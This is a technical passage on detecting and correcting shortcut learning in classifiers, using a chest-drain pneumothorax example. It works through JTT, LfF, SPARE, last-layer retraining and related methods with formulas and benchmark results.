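The factor $p^{\,q}$ is close to 1 for cases the network gets right with confidence, and close to 0 for cases it gets badly wrong. The loss therefore favours easy cases by giving hard ones less weight.

A network that has learned only the drain would give an undrained pneumothorax a $p$ of 0.022 and a drained one a $p$ of 0.82. Under the logarithmic loss, the gradient with respect to the score has magnitude $1-p$, so it is more than five times as large for the undrained case (0.98 against 0.18). With $q$ set to 0.5, the value that worked best for LfF when Liu and colleagues tuned it on Waterbirds and CelebA, multiplying by $p^{\,q}$ reduces these figures to 0.15 and 0.17. Training then does much less to correct the network's mistakes on undrained patients.

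LfF has no error set in the strict sense. It trains the biased model and the final model side by side and gives each case a weight between 0 and 1, recalculated as training proceeds:

$$W_i=\frac{L_i^{\text{biased}}}{L_i^{\text{biased}}+L_i^{\text{final}}}$$

Both losses here are ordinary logarithmic losses. If the final model still gives both labels 50%, an undrained pneumothorax has a weight of 0.85 and a drained one a weight of 0.23. Two cases just either side of JTT's cut-off get nearly the same weight, whereas JTT would include one and leave out the other.

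Nam and colleagues also tested whether the special loss was necessary. With 99% of the Colored MNIST training images aligned, LfF reached 74.0% on the uncorrelated test images. When they trained the biased model with the logarithmic loss instead, LfF reached only 49.9%, about the same as standard training alone. This biased model had partly learned the digits and classified about half of the conflicting cases correctly, so its loss no longer distinguished them from the aligned ones.

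JTT uses the logarithmic loss too, yet Liu and colleagues found that it outperformed LfF on all four of their datasets, with a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% against 78.0% on Waterbirds. Early stopping probably limits how much of the real task JTT's first model can learn, which would make a special loss like LfF's less important. The two methods also differ in how they use the first model, so the comparison doesn't show which way of biasing that model is better.

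### How much of the error set is conflicting

Garg and colleagues give a formula for the share of conflicting cases in the error set. It assumes the identification model follows the shortcut in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. Let $\rho$ be the share of aligned cases in the training data.

For an aligned case, the shortcut points to the right label, so the model is wrong only when it departs from the shortcut, with probability $\varepsilon$. Aligned errors therefore make up a fraction $\varepsilon\rho$ of all training cases. For a conflicting case, the model is wrong whenever it follows the shortcut, with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so conflicting errors make up a fraction $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)$. Dividing the conflicting errors by all errors gives

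$$P(\text{conflicting}\mid\text{error})=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

In the running example $\rho$ is 0.962. If the model always follows the drain, conflicting cases make up 100% of the error set. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 the error set contains about 372 conflicting and 192 aligned cases, so the conflicting share is 66%. At 0.05 it contains about 361 conflicting and 481 aligned cases, and the share falls to 43%. The error set still includes almost all the conflicting cases, but aligned ones now outnumber them because there are 25 times as many aligned cases overall.

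The two kinds of error are equally common when $\varepsilon=1-\rho$. Conflicting cases therefore make up most of the errors only if the model departs from the shortcut less often than the shortcut is wrong. In an archive where 0.5% of cases conflict, this requires the model to follow the shortcut more than 99.5% of the time. Error sets are therefore least reliable where the conflicting group is smallest.

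The derivation also requires $\varepsilon$ to be the same for aligned and conflicting cases. This assumption is strong because a network that has partly learned the disease will depart from the shortcut mostly in conflicting cases. It will also make different mistakes on common and rare labels.

### Testing the formula on Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a convenient test because its groups are known. Its images are photographs of birds cut out and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The label is the type of bird, and the background is the shortcut. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Garg and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.95 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.02, for which the formula predicts that 72% of the cases in the error set are conflicting.

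Liu and colleagues report each group's enrichment, which is how common the group was in JTT's error set relative to the training data. Multiplying enrichment by the group's share of the training data gives its share of the error set. They also report that the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), and that these made up 19.1% of the set. The error set must therefore have held about 257 images, which lets us calculate the last two columns below.

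| Group | Type | Training images | Enrichment | Share of error set | Share of group in error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | conflicting | 56 | 15.92 | 19% | 88% |
| Landbird on water | conflicting | 184 | 6.97 | 27% | 37% |
| Waterbird on water | aligned | 1,057 | 2.40 | 53% | 13% |
| Landbird on land | aligned | 3,498 | 0.02 | 1% | 0.1% |

Conflicting cases made up about 46% of the error set instead of the predicted 72%. More than half of the error set were waterbirds on water, for which the background points to the right answer. The error set also excluded nearly two thirds of the landbirds on water, so it contained only about half of all conflicting cases, whereas the formula's assumption implies it would contain 98% of them.

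Both discrepancies are consistent with a model that favours the more common label. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a half-trained network tends to predict "landbird" when its confidence is low. It then misclassifies some waterbirds even on water and classifies many landbirds correctly despite the water background. Liu and colleagues also suggest label imbalance as the reason for the aligned cases. Garg and colleagues mention class imbalance as a risk but expect the contamination to come from an oversized easy class, whereas the largest group in Waterbirds contributed almost none of it.

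The assumed $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 also looks optimistic for Garg and colleagues' own method, which trains its first model for a single epoch on Waterbirds. That model was right on 18.6% of test images in its worst group, but would have been right on only 2% if it had departed from the background 2% of the time. The assumption fits their five-class version of Colored MNIST much better. There, the first model had a worst-group accuracy of zero and an average accuracy of 20.7%, close to the 20% it would get by following colour alone.

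A more realistic formula gives each group $g$ its own error rate $e_g$ and size $n_g$:

$$P(\text{conflicting}\mid\text{error})=\frac{\sum_{g\ \text{conflicting}} n_g e_g}{\sum_{\text{all } g} n_g e_g}$$

With the Waterbirds error rates and pneumothorax as the rare label, the error set in the running example would contain 175 of the 200 undrained pneumothoraces and 67 of the 180 healthy patients with drains. It would also contain about 103 drained pneumothoraces and 9 healthy patients without drains, so 68% of the set would be conflicting cases. That is close to the 66% from the simple formula, but the mix of groups is quite different. Most of the healthy patients with drains would be missing from the set, and most of the contamination would come from patients with the disease.

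### Precision and recall on four datasets

For each of their four datasets, Liu and colleagues measured the error set's precision and recall for the worst group, the one with the lowest test accuracy under standard training. Precision is the share of the error set that belongs to this group, and recall is the share of the group that the error set contains. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a shortcut for contradiction. In CivilComments, it must recognise toxic online comments, and mentions of demographic identities are the shortcut.

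| Dataset | Worst group | Share of training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | blond men | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | neutral pairs with a negation word | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | toxic comments mentioning Christians | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

Recall is high on three of the four datasets. Low precision is not a failure in itself, because the error set may contain other groups that the model also performs badly on. But the enrichment figures show that recall can be high even when the model has not learned the shortcut.

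CivilComments is the clearest case. The error set contained about 96% of the toxic comments in every identity group and at most 1% of the harmless ones. Like the network in the second row of the first table, the identification model had evidently learned little more than that toxic comments are rare. The error set included the worst group only because that group's comments are toxic. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels on this dataset gives a worst-group accuracy comparable to group DRO's, which fits this reading.

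On CelebA, about three quarters of the error set were blond women, an aligned group with a rare label. Conflicting cases (blond men and non-blond women) made up less than a quarter of the error set, although they are 45% of the training data. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02, the formula would predict that they make up 98% of the error set. It fails because gender is a strong predictor of hair colour only for men. Hardly any men in the data are blond, but three quarters of the women are not blond either, so predicting "blond" for women would not reduce a model's average loss.

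Medical shortcuts can be one-sided in the same way. In the skin lesion data that Garg and colleagues use, coloured patches appear mostly on benign lesions, 7,420 of them, so a patch is good evidence that a lesion is benign. But a rule that lesions without a patch are malignant would be wrong for 9,861 benign lesions and right for at most 1,843 malignant ones. The formula should be used only where a model would plausibly follow the shortcut in both directions.

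Diseases are usually the rare label in hospital archives, so developers should check for the CivilComments pattern, which they can do without group labels. If the error set contains nearly all the diseased patients and almost no healthy ones, the identification model has probably learned only that the disease is rare. Such an error set still helps to balance the labels. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from JTT's error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they swapped every image in the error set for a random one from the same group, accuracy was still 86%. At least on Waterbirds, the proportions of the groups mattered more than the particular images.

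### Ranking cases by loss

An error set does not distinguish narrow misses from confident mistakes. A developer could instead select the cases with the highest loss. Distributionally robust optimisation of the conditional value at risk (CVaR DRO) does this without a separate first model by training at every step on the fraction of cases with the highest current loss.

Liu and colleagues found this selection unstable. On Waterbirds, the worst group made up between 1% and 10% of the high-loss cases, depending on when they were selected, compared with 19% of JTT's error set. At times the selection included as little as 20% of that group. On CelebA, the selection's precision was slightly higher than JTT's, but it contained so few cases that it included only 13% of the blond men.

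Frequent updating seems to be part of the problem. Recalculating JTT's error set from the final model every 10 epochs gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 88.6% when it was recalculated every 50 epochs. A likely reason is that conflicting cases leave the error set as soon as the model improves on them, and the model then drifts back to the shortcut. LfF also updates its example weights throughout training, but it calculates them partly from a separate model that stays biased.

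### Clustering early outputs

In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023) describe SPARE (short for "separate early and resample"). They train a network for one or two epochs on most benchmarks, then cluster its outputs within each label, whether or not the answers are wrong. They choose the number of clusters using a standard measure of how well separated the clusters are. The smaller clusters are supposed to contain the conflicting cases.

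The method rests on a mathematical analysis of a two-layer network, which behaves almost like a linear model at the start of training. After $t$ steps, the contributions of the disease feature and the shortcut to the output are approximately proportional to

$$t\,\lVert v_c\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad t\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}.$$

Here $\lVert v_c\rVert$ and $\lVert v_s\rVert$ are the strengths of the two features in the input, and $n_c$ is the number of cases with label $c$. Of the cases with the shortcut, $n_{c,s}$ have label $c$ and $n_{c',s}$ have the other label. For the drain, $n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}$ is 800 − 180 = 620, and $n_c$ is the 1,000 pneumothoraces. With the fivefold difference in strength assumed earlier, the drain's contribution grows about 15 times as fast as the lung finding's. Patients with the same diagnosis then get clearly different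 scores depending on whether they have a drain.

Clustering within each label should help with the rare-label problem. Suppose a network gives every patient a score below 50% but scores drained pneumothoraces higher than undrained ones. JTT would put all 1,000 pneumothorax cases in the error set, while SPARE could separate the 800 drained cases from the 200 undrained ones.

Yang and colleagues found that JTT wrongly counted many conflicting cases as aligned and that SPARE did so less often. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.6% with SPARE and 83.1% with JTT. Better identification explains only part of this gain. Combining SPARE's groups with JTT's way of repeating cases gave 86.2%, which differs from JTT's 83.1% by no more than the variation between training runs. SPARE's advantage over JTT was largest on UrbanCars, where each image contains two shortcuts, at 76.9% compared with 55.8%.

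On these benchmarks the researchers used group labels in the validation set to choose between the first and second epoch, so the results don't show what SPARE achieves without them. They came closer to working without group labels on Restricted ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs with no known shortcut. They inspected the clusters by eye after a few early epochs and noticed that the network was using green leaves to recognise insects. When they labelled the backgrounds to check, they found that SPARE had identified 92.8% of the conflicting cases, compared with 82.6% for JTT. This network was trained from scratch, and the clusters they show come from epoch 8, so the right early epoch still has to be found.

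### Signals that remain after training

Some methods use a fully trained model, so they don't need to find the right moment to stop training. Le and colleagues cluster the values in the network's second-to-last layer, because images with the same shortcut tend to lie close together there. In a hair colour model trained on CelebA, the clusters largely followed gender, age and beards, none of which had been labels in training. They also describe a method that looks for disagreement between an early-stopped model and a fully trained one. Another approach trains twin networks on separate halves of the data and collects the confident mistakes each makes on the other half.

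*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) tries to identify conflicting cases by blurring every training image by a fixed amount and flagging those whose predicted label changes. The idea is that a fully trained network classifies aligned cases by a rule that many images share but has memorised the conflicting ones individually, so its predictions for the conflicting cases change more easily. The method needs no early stopping or threshold, only two runs of the finished model on each image.

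On Waterbirds, the blur changed the answer for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% and 3.5% of the two aligned groups. It flagged 462 images, of which 169 were conflicting, for a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. By the calculation above, JTT's error set had a recall of about 49% and a precision of about 46% for the same 240 conflicting images. The blur therefore found more of them but also raised more false alarms, most of which came from the largest group, landbirds on land. Kumar then retrained the network, balancing the flagged and unflagged images within each label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the balancing used the true group labels.

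The result is promising, but the study was very small. It used one dataset and one training run, tried only one strength of blur on Waterbirds, and did not run competing methods under the same conditions. Blur may also suit Waterbirds especially well. A water background remains recognisable when blurred, so the network's predictions for aligned cases stay the same. A chest drain is a thin line that the same blur could erase. The network's predictions might then change for drained pneumothoraces as well, and the flags would mix aligned with conflicting cases. A developer would already need some idea of what the shortcut looks like to choose a perturbation that leaves it intact.

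## The second stage: training again with the errors weighted up

Conflicting cases make up only 3.8% of the archive in the running example, so a second network trained in the ordinary way would learn the drain again. JTT therefore gives the error set $E$ more weight. The final model minimises

$$J(\theta)=\lambda\sum_{i\in E}L_i(\theta)+\sum_{i\notin E}L_i(\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ is the upweight factor. In practice Liu and colleagues simply repeat images. In each epoch the network trains $\lambda$ times on every image in the error set and once on every other image. A factor of 1 gives standard training.

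### How large the upweight factor should be

Liu and colleagues chose the factor by trying several values and comparing them on validation images with group labels. For the running example, a value also follows from some simple arithmetic that is not in their paper. Suppose the error set contains exactly the 200 undrained pneumothoraces and the 180 healthy patients with drains. The weighted data then hold 800 drained and $200\lambda$ undrained pneumothoraces, along with $180\lambda$ healthy patients with a drain and 8,820 without. The odds ratio compares the odds of having a drain among diseased and healthy patients:

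$$\frac{800/(200\lambda)}{180\lambda/8820}=\frac{800\times 8820}{200\times 180\times\lambda^2}=\frac{196}{\lambda^2}$$

The factor is squared because it multiplies the weight of both conflicting groups. The drain stops predicting disease when the odds ratio is 1, which happens at $\lambda=\sqrt{196}=14$. For any archive whose error set contains all the conflicting cases and no others, the factor that cancels the shortcut is the square root of the original odds ratio.

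The table shows the effect of five factors. The last two columns give the best possible score for a patient with visible air around the lung, using the detection rates assumed earlier.

| Upweight factor | Diseased, of those with a drain | Diseased, of those without | Score with air and drain | Score with air, no drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 2% | 98% | 17% |
| 5 | 47% | 10% | 89% | 51% |
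| 14 | 24% | 24% | 74% | 74% |
| 20 | 18% | 31% | 67% | 80% |
| 50 | 8% | 53% | 44% | 91% |

At a factor of 5, a drain still counts as evidence for a pneumothorax, but at 20 it counts as evidence against one. At 50, the best predictor would miss all 800 drained pneumothoraces at a cut-off of 50%. Between about 5 and 40, the same cut-off separates patients by the lung finding alone, and accuracy is 90% in every group. Worst-group accuracy can therefore be high while the drain still shifts every score. The range depends on how visible the disease is. If air around the lung multiplied the odds of disease by 4 instead of 9, it would shrink to between about 11 and 18.

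Weighting up every error by a single factor also makes the disease look more common than it is. With a factor of 14, pneumothorax makes up 24% of the weighted data but only 10% of the archive, so the final model's scores are too high to read as probabilities. *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) describes weights without this side effect. Each case gets the weight $P(y)/P(y\mid a)$, the overall frequency of its label divided by the frequency of that label among cases with the same shortcut value. In the running example, this is 4.5 for undrained pneumothoraces, 4.9 for healthy patients with drains, 0.12 for drained pneumothoraces and 0.92 for everyone else. Pneumothorax then makes up 10% of the weighted cases both with and without a drain. But these weights require a record of the shortcut, or a first model that predicts the label from the shortcut alone.

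### The factor for a realistic error set

The square-root rule gives a factor of 19 for Waterbirds, where the odds ratio between background and bird is about 359, but a factor of 100 worked best for Liu and colleagues. Much of the difference arises because their error set left out nearly two thirds of the landbirds on water and included many waterbirds on water. Repeating those waterbirds strengthens the shortcut. Combining the group counts worked out earlier with a factor of 100 gives the following weighted data.

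| Group | Share of training data | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 16% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 48% |
| Landbird on land | 73% | 13% |

The odds ratio falls from 359 to about 1.6, so the background has almost stopped predicting the bird. A factor of 19 would have left the ratio at about 9. The chest example also needs a larger factor. The error set estimated earlier from the Waterbirds error rates contains 175 undrained pneumothoraces but only 67 healthy patients with drains, so the drain stops predicting disease at a factor of about 89 instead of 14. A developer who does not know the composition of the error set cannot calculate the factor and has to find it by tuning.

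### Why the weights can wear off

All of this assumes that the network cannot fit every training image. If it can, its loss on each image is close to zero, so weighting the first-stage errors fourteen times as heavily has little effect.

In the running example, such a network might still follow the drain. It would then have 380 exceptions to memorise, compared with 1,000 if it followed the lung finding, which is wrong in 10% of cases. At a factor of 14, the weights make the lung finding the better rule for a network that cannot memorise, because the drain rule's mistakes count as 5,320 cases and the lung rule's as only 1,494. But a network needs to memorise an image only once, however often it appears, so the drain rule still requires less memorisation. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* proposes this explanation, that large networks prefer solutions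 with fewer cases to memorise. In its experiments on CelebA, which gave all groups equal weight and varied the size of the network, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while the large ones, which fitted all the training images, had errors above 60%.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected how many images the networks classified as dogs early in training, but there was no clear relation after 1,000 epochs. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the answer, compared with 78% agreement among runs that differed only in their random starting point. Discarding images of one class did have a lasting effect.

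These weights depended on the class and not on a shortcut, so the study is indirect evidence about JTT. Their effect also faded slowly. A language model that developers normally fine-tune for three or four epochs needed more than 100 before its predictions settled, so ordinary training may well end while the weights still affect the predictions.

The theory explains why they fade. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, start with a linear model and the squared error as its loss. Each training step changes the parameters by

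$$-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the image as a list of numbers, $f(x_i)$ the prediction, $q_i$ the weight and $\eta$ the step size. The weights alter how much of each image a step adds to the parameters, but every step is still a sum of multiples of the training images. When the model has more parameters than there are images, only one point that it can reach in this way fits all the labels (provided that no image is a combination of the others). Training that reaches a perfect fit must therefore end there, whatever the weights. The researchers checked this on six images of handwritten digits, where standard training, fixed weights and group DRO all arrived at the same parameters. They also prove a version for extremely wide networks.

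With the logarithmic loss, no finite parameters bring the loss to zero, so training keeps enlarging the scores. For a case that the model already classifies correctly by a wide margin $m$, the loss is roughly $e^{-m}$, and

$$\lambda e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln\lambda)}.$$

Upweighting is like subtracting $\ln\lambda$ from the margin. For a factor of 100 that is 4.6, which is large relative to a margin of 5 but negligible relative to 500. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of how this effect fades as the margin grows. Zhai and colleagues extend the result for linear models to weights that change during training.

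### Early stopping and strong regularisation

Developers can keep the weights effective by preventing the final model from fitting the training data perfectly. They can stop training early or use a strong L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the parameters to the loss. The penalty has to worsen the fit to the training data noticeably for the weights to make a difference. Zhai and colleagues prove for wide networks that if the training loss can still fall below a small value $\varepsilon$, the predictions end up within roughly $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of those from standard training.

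Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on Waterbirds with known groups. Its worst-group accuracy was 76.9% with ordinary regularisation, 84.6% with a strong penalty and 86.0% with early stopping. Under standard training, worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% with ordinary regularisation to 21.3% with the strong penalty and 6.7% with early stopping. Regularisation and weighting only work together, because a network that cannot fit every case will misclassify some, and without weights it misclassifies the rare ones.

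The settings that Liu and colleagues selected for JTT fit this well. On Waterbirds, they trained the final model with an L2 penalty of 1, ten thousand times the 0.0001 they selected for standard training, and chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy. A developer who copies the upweight factor but keeps the usual penalty and trains to convergence may get little from the method. One warning sign is a final model that classifies every training image correctly, including the whole error set.

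It is less certain how far the theory applies to real networks. The proofs cover linear models and extremely wide networks trained for a very long time, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping helps on some easy tasks. They also cite large comparisons on practical problems where reweighting did not significantly improve on standard training, even with early stopping.

### Which images need the extra weight

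Upweighting exactly the conflicting cases, which JTT tries to approximate, gave worse results than JTT itself. When Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upweight only the two conflicting groups, worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT. The likely reason is that one label remains rare. At a factor of 19, the background would no longer predict the bird, but waterbirds would still make up only 23% of the weighted data. JTT's error set is not limited to conflicting cases, and upweighting it also raises the weight of the rare label. The true group labels are more useful when each group can have its own weight. Sagawa and colleagues reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA by giving all groups equal total weight, although the same scheme scored 64.8% on MultiNLI, slightly below standard training.

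The earlier finding that swapping error-set images within their groups loses only 0.7 points fits this, since such a swap changes neither the shortcut nor the label balance. Liu and colleagues also replaced the aligned cases in the Waterbirds error set with random aligned cases, and worst-group accuracy fell significantly. Most of the aligned cases in the error set were waterbirds, while a random aligned case is usually a landbird on land, so the replacement removed much of the extra weight on the rare label.

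The six-point loss from removing waterbirds on water is harder to interpret, because the best factor depends on the error set. Without those images, a factor of 100 would push the odds ratio down to about 0.1 and make the background a strong predictor in the wrong direction. The researchers say they kept the factor fixed in a related removal test. If they did so here too, part of the loss may come from using too high a factor for the smaller set, and a lower factor might have recovered that part.

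### Fixed and moving error sets

CVaR DRO differs from JTT in two ways, since it chooses its cases again at every step and ignores all the others:

$$L_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i\in H_\alpha(\theta)}L_i(\theta)$$

Here $H_\alpha(\theta)$ is the fraction $\alpha$ of cases with the highest loss under the current model. This objective is useful because it limits the average loss of every group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, without requiring anyone to identify the groups.

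The running example suggests why the choice of cases is so unstable. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.038 and the model predicts disease from the presence of a drain. The selected cases are then the 380 conflicting ones, among which every patient with a drain is healthy and every patient without one is diseased. A model trained only on these cases learns the opposite rule, so the aligned cases then have the highest loss and are selected next. JTT avoids this by keeping the aligned cases in the training data with a weight of 1.

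JTT also performs worse when it updates its error set often, but accuracy does not rise steadily as updates become less frequent. In the Waterbirds test described earlier, Liu and colleagues got lower accuracy when they updated the set every 20 epochs (72.1%) than when they updated it every 10. Updating every 30 epochs gave 86.8%, about the same as the 86.7% with a fixed set, so occasional updates seem harmless.

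### Benchmark results from 2021 and later

The table gives the worst-group test accuracies that Liu and colleagues reported in 2021. They tuned every method on validation data with group labels.

| Method | Group labels for training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | no | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
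| LfF | no | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | no | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

JTT improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over standard training and closed 75% of the gap to group DRO. On MultiNLI, where the worst group made up only 2.2% of the error set, it closed only about half of the gap. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points across the four datasets and by 7.6 points on CelebA. A hospital would notice that drop, because most of its patients belong to the groups where the shortcut gives the right answer.

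Later methods have overtaken these figures, and JTT is now mainly a simple baseline. SPARE did so on Waterbirds. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, report improving on the best published results for Waterbirds and MultiNLI among methods that train without group labels. Le and colleagues claim better results than all annotation-free methods on their three benchmarks, and they use no group labels for validation either. All three results come from the methods' own developers and were obtained under different conditions, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

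### Other ways to use a biased first model

Every method needs an assumption about which feature is the shortcut, because the shortcut cannot be identified from images and diagnoses alone. Puli and colleagues prove this by constructing two sets of hypothetical hospitals that can produce the same training data. Only the first of two features stays reliable across every hospital in one set, and only the second does in the other. Any algorithm that does well in one set must do worse than chance somewhere in the other, even though a 90% accurate predictor exists for each. JTT assumes that the identification model's mistakes come from the shortcut.

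The same researchers suggest instead training the first model on images damaged so that little sign of the disease survives, for example by shuffling patches. If the model still predicts better than chance, it must be using the shortcut. In their experiments, JTT worked better with this first model than with its usual one. As with Kumar's blur, however, the damage must leave the shortcut intact.

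LfF has no upweight factor to tune, because its weights come from the losses of its two networks. At the start, when the biased model has learned only the drain and the final model does not yet favour either feature, the weights reduce the odds ratio in the running example from 196 to about 2.3. If the final model then learns the lung finding, its loss falls on conflicting cases with visible air, and their weight rises towards 1. If it starts to rely on the drain instead, the two losses become more alike and all the weights approach one half, which amounts to standard training. LfF therefore depends on the biased model staying biased and the final model starting to learn the lung finding rather than the drain. Liu and colleagues suspect that alternating between training the two networks makes the process less stable.

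Correct-n-Contrast, from 2022, uses the first model's predictions to pair images. Qiu and colleagues describe a positive pair as two images with the same label but different predictions, and a negative pair as two with different labels but the same prediction. Developers then train a second network with a contrastive loss, which makes its internal representations similar within positive pairs and different within negative ones. If the first model relies on the drain, every positive pair of pneumothoraces includes one image with a drain and one without. The rare group therefore appears as often as the common one, and the network has to represent what the two images share apart from the drain. The method assumes that differences in prediction reflect the shortcut, so developers must tune the first model to avoid both underfitting and overfitting. Training also takes about ten times as long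 as for a standard model.

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) appeared at the same time as JTT. It uses the first model's errors to infer group labels, or "environments", and then trains a second model whose predictions should relate to the diagnosis in the same way in each. In the running example, the error set could be one environment and the remaining cases the other. The drain always points to the wrong diagnosis in the error set and to the right one in the rest, so the second model cannot rely on it. Air around the lung multiplies the odds of disease by 9 in both environments, but 53% of the error set has a pneumothorax, compared with 8% of the rest. The same lung finding therefore leads to different probabilities of disease in the two environments unless the developer corrects for the difference in prevalence. EIIL assumes that the relation between the shortcut and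 the label differs between the inferred environments, while the relation between the disease signs and the label stays the same.

Le and colleagues leave the parameters of a trained network unchanged and learn only which to switch off. A contrastive loss breaks up the clusters of internal representations described earlier, and a penalty favours dropping connections that the task does not need. The method assumes that the clusters correspond to the shortcut and that part of the network already recognises the disease without using the shortcut.

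### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer turns the features computed by the earlier layers into a score. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), the method of Qiu and colleagues, retrains this layer alone. Developers set aside 20% of the training data and train an ordinary model on the other 80% until it converges. They then apply it to the images they set aside, where it still makes mistakes because it has never seen them. Each of these images receives a weight proportional to

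$$\frac{e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}}{n_{y_i}},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct label and $n_{y_i}$ is the number of set-aside images with that label. The setting $\gamma$ determines how strongly poor predictions count, and at zero the weights only balance the labels. Finally, the developers retrain the last layer on the weighted images, with a penalty that keeps it close to its original parameters.

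If the first model had learned only the drain, the drain would stop predicting disease at a $\gamma$ of about 3.3. Conflicting cases would then weigh 14 times as much as aligned cases with the same diagnosis, which is also the ratio JTT needs. On Waterbirds, a $\gamma$ of 4.4 gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight.

AFR needs no early stopping in its first stage, and retraining the last layer can take less than a minute. It would suit a hospital with a finished classifier if the hospital can read out the features, change the last layer and supply labelled images that the developers did not use for training. The drawback is that the new last layer would depend heavily on a small number of images that conflict with the shortcut. A fifth of the example archive contains 76 of these, 40 of undrained pneumothoraces and 36 of healthy patients with drains.

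Deep feature reweighting (DFR), an earlier method, retrains the last layer on a set with equal-sized groups. It doesn't apply weights or use the first model's errors, but someone has to record whether each set-aside image contains the shortcut. In the running example, that would mean checking 2,000 radiographs for drains and keeping 36 from each group, 144 in all. Qiu and colleagues say that DFR performs similarly to group DRO.

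Both methods assume that standard training produces good features for the disease but combines them badly. This is plausible for a large network trained on many clear examples. If the earlier layers detect the drain well but barely detect the edge of a collapsed lung, retraining only the last layer cannot supply the missing information, and the developer has to retrain the earlier layers too.

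## When hidden subgroups make the error set misleading

So far the running example has had one shortcut and one kind of pneumothorax. A real archive has more of both, most of them unrecorded. A hidden subgroup is a set of cases that no recorded label distinguishes but on which the model performs differently. Undrained pneumothoraces were a hidden subgroup until the radiologist on Oakden-Rayner's team noticed them. Two-stage methods can find such cases when a single shortcut explains the first model's mistakes. But other hidden subgroups can keep conflicting cases out of the error set or fill it with cases unrelated to the shortcut.

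Researchers usually study these problems one at a time. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), for example, describes three chest X-ray models with one planted fault each. One learned a false link between medical devices and the absence of pneumothorax, another was trained on too few side views of enlarged hearts, and the third was trained on some wrong labels. A hospital archive can have all three faults at once, and the error set does not show which one caused a given error.

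### A second shortcut keeps conflicting cases out

Suppose a portable scanner imaged 150 of the 200 undrained pneumothoraces and 100 healthy patients without a drain. The first model learns to predict disease whenever it detects a drain or the portable scanner. This rule is right in 9,670 of the 10,000 cases, 50 more than the drain rule, so standard training favors it.

| Group | Images | First model | Count after weighting by 14 |
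|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 800 | right | 800 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain, portable | 150 | right | 150 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain, fixed scanner | 50 | wrong | 700 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 180 | wrong | 2,520 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain, portable | 100 | wrong | 1,400 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain, fixed scanner | 8,720 | right | 8,720 |

The error set now has 330 images but only 50 of the undrained pneumothoraces. The other 150 are missing because the model gets them right, although for a bad reason. A factor of 14 cancelled the drain when the error set was perfect. Here it reduces the odds ratio between drain and disease from 196 to

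$$\frac{800/(150+14\times 50)}{(14\times 180)/(8720+14\times 100)}=\frac{800/850}{2520/10120}\approx 3.8.$$

Most of the remaining link comes from the 150 missing counterexamples. If the error set had included them, the odds ratio would be about 1.15. The rest comes from the 100 healthy portable cases, whose extra weight makes the absence of a drain look more like a sign of health.

An odds ratio of 3.8 is much smaller than 196, but it still changes the diagnoses. If the detection rates for air around the lung are the same as before, and the scanner adds no information about patients with a drain, a patient with visible air scores 74% with a drain, 49% without a drain on the portable scanner, and 42% without a drain on the fixed scanner. At a cut-off of 50%, the best predictor on the weighted data misses all 200 undrained pneumothoraces, as did the best predictor on the unweighted data. A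 cut-off of 40% would solve this, but a developer without group labels has no obvious reason to choose it.

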